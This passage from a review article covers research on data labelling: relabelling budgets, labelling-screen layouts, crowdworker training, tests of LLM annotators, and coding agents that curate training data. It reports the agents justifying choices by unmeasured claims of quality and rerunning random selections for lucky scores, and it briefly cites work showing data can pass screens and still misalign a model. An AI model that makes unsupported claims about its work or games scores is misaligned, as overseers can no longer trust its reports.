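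Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners regularly found wrong labels in public datasets but generally didn't document or publish them. Without a record, each new team has to spend time finding the same errors again.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that rankings of programming models follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks if one exists. The second score is especially useful because corrections create several versions of the same test. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the original HLE and 43% on the revised one, a larger difference than the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the original.

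## Experiments that change how data is labelled or chosen

Audits rarely show which changes to the process would prevent wrong labels, so researchers also run controlled trials. The trials on budgets, labelling screens and crowdworker training date from 2008 to 2023 and concern human labels. More recent trials test whether a language model can replace annotators or the engineers who choose the data.

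### A second label or a new example

A team with money left over can pay for another label on an example it already has, or for a new example. Sheng and colleagues compared the two options in 2008 on 12 existing datasets, each with two possible labels. They hid the correct labels and simulated annotators with a program that gave the correct label with a fixed probability and the wrong one otherwise. They trained a simple model on the results, scored it on correctly labelled examples, and ran the whole experiment ten times.

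Extra labels for existing examples help most when the current labels are poor and the model has already seen so many examples that a few more add little. On a mushroom dataset, with 100 examples and annotators who were right 60% of the time, extra labels improved the model more than new examples did. With 50 examples and annotators who were right 80% of the time, new examples were better. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label and annotators were right 60% of the time, buying five labels per example beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

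Choosing which examples to relabel made a further difference. In this comparison, every example started with three labels from annotators who were right 60% of the time.

| How the program chose examples to relabel | Model's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each in turn | 73.65% |
| Those whose labels left the most doubt | 76.35% |
| Those on which a model was least sure | 78.77% |
| Both kinds of doubt combined | 79.46% |

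Relabelling the examples with the most evenly split labels worked badly in the long run. This rule kept selecting the same few examples and never returned to those with three identical wrong labels. Such examples are common when annotators are this unreliable. If each answer is correct for half the examples, three matching labels are wrong 23% of the time.

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, ran a similar comparison with labels from real annotators and a budget of 12,000 labels. The first option was to label 12,000 examples once each, and the second was to label 4,000 examples three times each and take the majority label. The third was to label 10,000 examples once each, train a model on them, and buy two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples whose labels the model scored as least plausible. The table gives scores averaged across models of different sizes.

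| Use of 12,000 labels | Offensive language | Whether one sentence follows from another | Sentiment | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples once | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 examples three times | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 10,000 once, then 1,000 relabelled | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Labelling everything three times did worse than labelling everything once in all 11 combinations of task and model. Targeted relabelling gained between 0.1 and 0.7 points over single labels, but this advantage is less certain because it is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs of the same method. Relabelling 1,000 random examples instead gave lower scores on all four tasks, so the choice of examples probably matters. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the labels the model picked out conflicted with the reference answer.

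The two studies don't really contradict each other. Sheng and colleagues saw the largest benefits with annotators who were wrong 40% of the time or with expensive examples, while Chen and colleagues used ordinary crowd labels and treated examples as free. A team with $6,000 to label freely available comments at $0.10 a label could follow Chen and colleagues by labelling 50,000 comments once and buying two more labels for each of the 5,000 most doubtful. This advice applies to training data. In a test set, the method would leave uncorrected the wrong labels that the model rates as likely, and those mistakes can distort a ranking.

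### The layout of the labelling screen

Annotators' answers also depend on how a team asks the question. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 American crowdworkers in late 2022 to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every worker read the same definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each worker one of five screen layouts and up to 50 tweets, and collected three sets of labels per tweet for every layout.

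| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

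The share of tweets labelled as hate speech was a quarter higher with one layout than with another, although the tweets and definitions were the same. Putting both questions on a single screen takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common design in practice. It also produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because someone who has ticked one box thinks less about the other. When people went through all their tweets twice, once for each question, they gave fewer positive answers to whichever question came second. The researchers suggest that tiredness lowered the quality of the second round.

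They then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. On a test set that combined all five, accuracy at recognising offensive language ranged from 77.2% for the single-screen model to 80.2% for the best one. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. These scores weight accuracy on positive and negative tweets equally. The differences are modest, but a team comparing two models could easily attribute a difference of this size to a better model.

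The trial can't show which layout is best, because nobody knows how many of the tweets "really" contain hate speech. But a team can avoid a misleading shift in its data by keeping the layout the same throughout a project. If it switches from one screen to two halfway through, the share of tweets labelled offensive may rise by seven percentage points even if what people post hasn't changed.

### Training and feedback for crowdworkers

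Instruction might matter more when workers write questions than when they tick boxes, because writing a good question takes more skill. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to write multiple-choice questions about short passages, aiming for questions that people could answer reliably but that were difficult for models. The researchers randomly divided the workers into four groups, and each group wrote about 1,500 questions.

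The first group only wrote questions. The second also explained each one, which was meant to make them think harder. Workers in the third group took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three small rounds. After each round, experts graded their questions and sent feedback, and only the best 80% of workers continued. The fourth group had the same tutorial and rounds, but after the first round its strongest members did the grading.

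To measure difficulty, the researchers compared people's accuracy with that of RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on questions where all the checkers had agreed.

| Group | People | RoBERTa | Gap in points | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 99.1% | 92.1% | 7.0 | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.5 | $2.00 |
| Expert feedback | 99.3% | 85.4% | 13.9 | $3.76 |
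| Feedback from other workers | 98.6% | 88.9% | 9.7 | $5.00 |

Explanations didn't help, and many were duplicates or too general to reveal any reasoning. Expert feedback doubled the gap. Counting the experts' time raises its cost to $4.23 per question, but most of that is the one-off expense of training the workers. If the same workers went on to write 20,000 questions, their training would add only about 20 cents to each.

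Some of the extra difficulty came from less clear questions. The checkers agreed unanimously on 71% of the first group's questions but only 58% of those from the group with expert feedback. When the researchers included the disputed questions, a second, stronger model trailed people by 3.0 points on the expert-feedback questions and 3.3 on the first group's, so expert feedback no longer widened the gap. The trial also can't separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, because only a fifth of the workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round, and they might have written better questions than the rest even without feedback.

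Current models are far stronger than RoBERTa, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the result is still relevant to the contractors who write rubrics and "stumpers" today. Most workers in the American union survey said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. This trial suggests that vendors who save money on training and expert review may be getting easier or poorer questions as a result.

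### When a language model can replace an annotator

A language model can label thousands of items in the time a person labels a few, but a high accuracy score doesn't establish that it is good enough. Individual annotators also disagree with the majority label, so a model that matches that label 80% of the time might be better or worse than a typical annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with each annotator in turn. The test requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

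Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem have all labelled the same 100 comments. For each comment, the team checks whether Ana's label or the model's matches Ben's and Cem's more closely. The two match equally well on 80 comments, Ana's matches better on 12, and the model's matches better on eight. Ana is therefore at least as good as the model on 92% of comments, and the model is at least as good as Ana on 88%.

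Because the model is cheaper, the test gives it an allowance of 20 percentage points against experts, 15 against trained annotators and 10 against crowdworkers. The model beats Ana if its 88% is significantly higher than her 92% minus the allowance. It beats her if she is an expert, since the threshold is then 72%. It doesn't if she is a crowdworker, since the threshold is then 82% and the six-point difference could be due to chance. The team repeats the comparison for Ben and Cem, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the annotators.

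A model can pass the test even if its labels are somewhat worse than those of the people it replaces. The allowed gap is largest for experts, whose labels may matter most. A hospital should consider whether the expense of radiologists justifies accepting worse labels.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompt, but results varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on colour, but the models struggled to judge whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border. In a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten qualities. Those four often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped nearly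 every model, but asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the labels worse.

This test requires the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three people's labels for each item and replaces one at random with the model's. It then calculates agreement, using Krippendorff's alpha, with and without the replacement. By default, the model passes if it increases disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if three people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so disagreement may rise to 0.44 and alpha may fall to 0.56. The test repeats the calculation on hundreds of resampled versions of the data to check that a pass isn't due to luck.

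The researchers applied this to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. With a standard step-by-step prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35.3%. When each model used the best of up to five kinds of prompt, the share rose to 47.3%. The second figure is slightly too high, because a model with more attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. These are its results on six tasks with the standard prompt.

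| Task | Alpha, three people | Alpha, two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Moral judgements of anecdotes | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Experts' ratings of image captions | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 |

Every text model passed on the restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness, loneliness, image captions or hate speech. People agreed most about loneliness, where the model did badly, so agreement between people doesn't predict success. A team also can't infer from one task that a model will do well on another, even if both involve reading short texts. Stronger models have come out since, so some of these failures may be out of date. A team can check its own task with about 100 items that several people have labelled.

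There is some evidence that models that pass are at least as accurate as people. One image dataset also has reference answers, and people were right on 94% of its pictures. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is less informative when annotators barely agree. If alpha is below 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass, and several of the datasets on preferences for generated speech or video were in this range. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators, such as ignoring hateful jokes because the guideline says to.

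A model can also pass the test overall but fail it for a minority group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When they ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed for Latinx annotators. A company that wants to know what different users consider safe would need to run the separate tests.

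### How a prompt can change a study's conclusion

Social scientists often use labels to compare groups, and labels from a fairly accurate model can still mislead them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) found that the choice of model and prompt can reverse a study's conclusion.

For example, a study might compare 1,000 comments from each of two forums, where 20% of the comments on each are hateful. With one prompt, a model catches 90% of the hateful comments on both forums. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments on the first forum and 10% on the second, where people use more slang. It therefore labels 22% of comments as hateful on the first forum and 26% on the second, a statistically significant difference even though the true rates are equal. Yet the model labels 92% of all the comments correctly. With another prompt that handles the slang better, the study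 would find no difference.

A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the one with the most interesting result makes this worse, even without meaning to cheat. Choosing the prompt before seeing any results would help, as would having people label a random sample from each forum. These samples should be large enough to compare the model's mistakes on the two forums, since the model's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

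Companies already combine models and people in other ways. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set at the software company Atlassian. GPT-4o helped to label ten of its 14 tasks, a model then judged the labels, and experts reviewed some of those with low confidence scores. Limiting expert review in this way saves time but misses mistakes that received high confidence scores.

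### Agents that choose the training data

A team that builds a training set from a large pool has to try a selection, train a model, look at the scores and revise. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this. It introduces Curation-Bench, in which an agent chooses the data while everything else stays fixed. The agents were general-purpose programming systems, such as Claude Code and Codex, that can read files and write and run programs.

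In the main task, an agent had to pick 10,000 examples from a pool of about 665,000 image-and-text exercises to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Each session had ten rounds. In each round, the agent could inspect the pool and earlier results, write a selection program and submit a dataset. A fixed procedure then trained the model and returned its scores on eight benchmarks. The agent could not change the training settings, the scoring or an automatic check for leaked test questions.

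| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None of the pool | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples | 31.9 |
| 10,000 chosen by Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| 10,000 chosen by Codex | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by ICONS, a published method | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS, another published method | 33.6 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code | 33.7 |
| The whole pool | 37.1 |

The agents had little trouble running the process, with fewer than ten of more than 500 rounds crashing for reasons other than outside incidents. With no special guidance, the best agents roughly matched methods researchers had designed for the purpose. In a smaller experiment on choosing captioned images, Claude Code beat the strongest existing filter, scoring 0.166 against 0.147.

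The comparison with random selection slightly overstates the agents' advantage, because an agent's result is the best of its ten rounds, while 31.9 is the average of ten random selections. The best random selection scored 32.5, so Claude Code's advantage is about 1.2 points rather than 1.8. The agents also saw scores from the eight benchmarks used for their final result, so they may have found data that suits those benchmarks in particular.

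The agents' research was less impressive than their scores. Once an agent found a way of selecting data that worked, it mostly made small adjustments. In one session, Claude Code first balanced the sources in the pool, then spent most of the remaining rounds changing how many examples came from each. Agents often justified a choice by saying it would improve quality or diversity, without measuring either. Kang and colleagues call this "vibe optimization". Other common failures were trying different random selections in the hope of a lucky score, ignoring methods the researchers had supplied, and reading the average score without looking at what the model got wrong.

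Giving Claude Code a list of possible strategies made it try new kinds of selection more often, in 43% of rounds instead of 27%, but didn't raise its best score. Requiring it to write down evidence and a hypothesis before each change lowered the average to 32.9. The most successful rule required every round to adapt a published method. It raised the average to 34.0, and one session reached 34.9.

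In that session, the agent chose examples on which the model made large errors, since the model could learn the most from them, and then removed those with the largest errors, which were likely to be faulty. Chen and colleagues had also used the size of the error to find labels that needed checking. An example that a model gets badly wrong may be informative or mislabelled, and the size of the error isn't always enough to determine which.

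Kang and colleagues emphasise that this agent outperformed published methods that used ten times as much data. Its best session did, but its average of 34.0 is slightly below the 34.1 and 34.5 those methods achieved with 100,000 examples. The ratings of the agents' research also need some caution, because the model used to classify rounds as new, well grounded or shallow was Claude Opus 4.7, which was also running Claude Code and so was rating its own work.

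The check for leaked questions looked only for text that closely matched the benchmarks. Screens for harmful content also have limits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that data can pass such a screen and still harm the model trained on it.

### From a trial to an industrial project

Most of these experiments are much smaller and shorter than the projects they might inform. The crowdworkers in the study by Kern and colleagues labelled at most 50 tweets each. Annotators at the Indian centres did similar tasks for weeks, consulted their neighbours and received new rules halfway through. A layout that makes people think carefully about 50 tweets might only slow them down after they have labelled thousands. The crowdworkers who wrote questions earned at least $15 an hour by design, and feedback may help people less when they are rushing to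 meet a target.

None of the trials changed the guideline after labelling had begun, although practitioners describe such changes as routine. This matters because the value of one choice can depend on another. Buying extra labels for doubtful comments makes sense if annotators have been careless, but not if the problem is a rule in the guideline, such as "any slur counts".

The researchers also measured results soon after training. Interviewees in high-stakes fields described faults that took two or three years to surface, which a benchmark score after each round can't detect. The tests for LLM annotators have a similar weakness. A model that passes a test on comments from March may fail on comments from September, when people are arguing about something else, and by then the team may have stopped paying anyone to label the comments that would reveal the failure.

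A company could run a longer trial on its own work. For example, it could promise half its annotators an answer to any question within an hour, leave the other half with the usual delays, and have experts check a random sample of each group's labels after six months. It would need about 3,200 checked labels per group to detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%, and more if annotators differ greatly in skill. At $5 a check, 3,200 per group would cost $32,000 in total. The company would also have to keep the groups apart, because annotators who passed answers to the other group would spoil the comparison.
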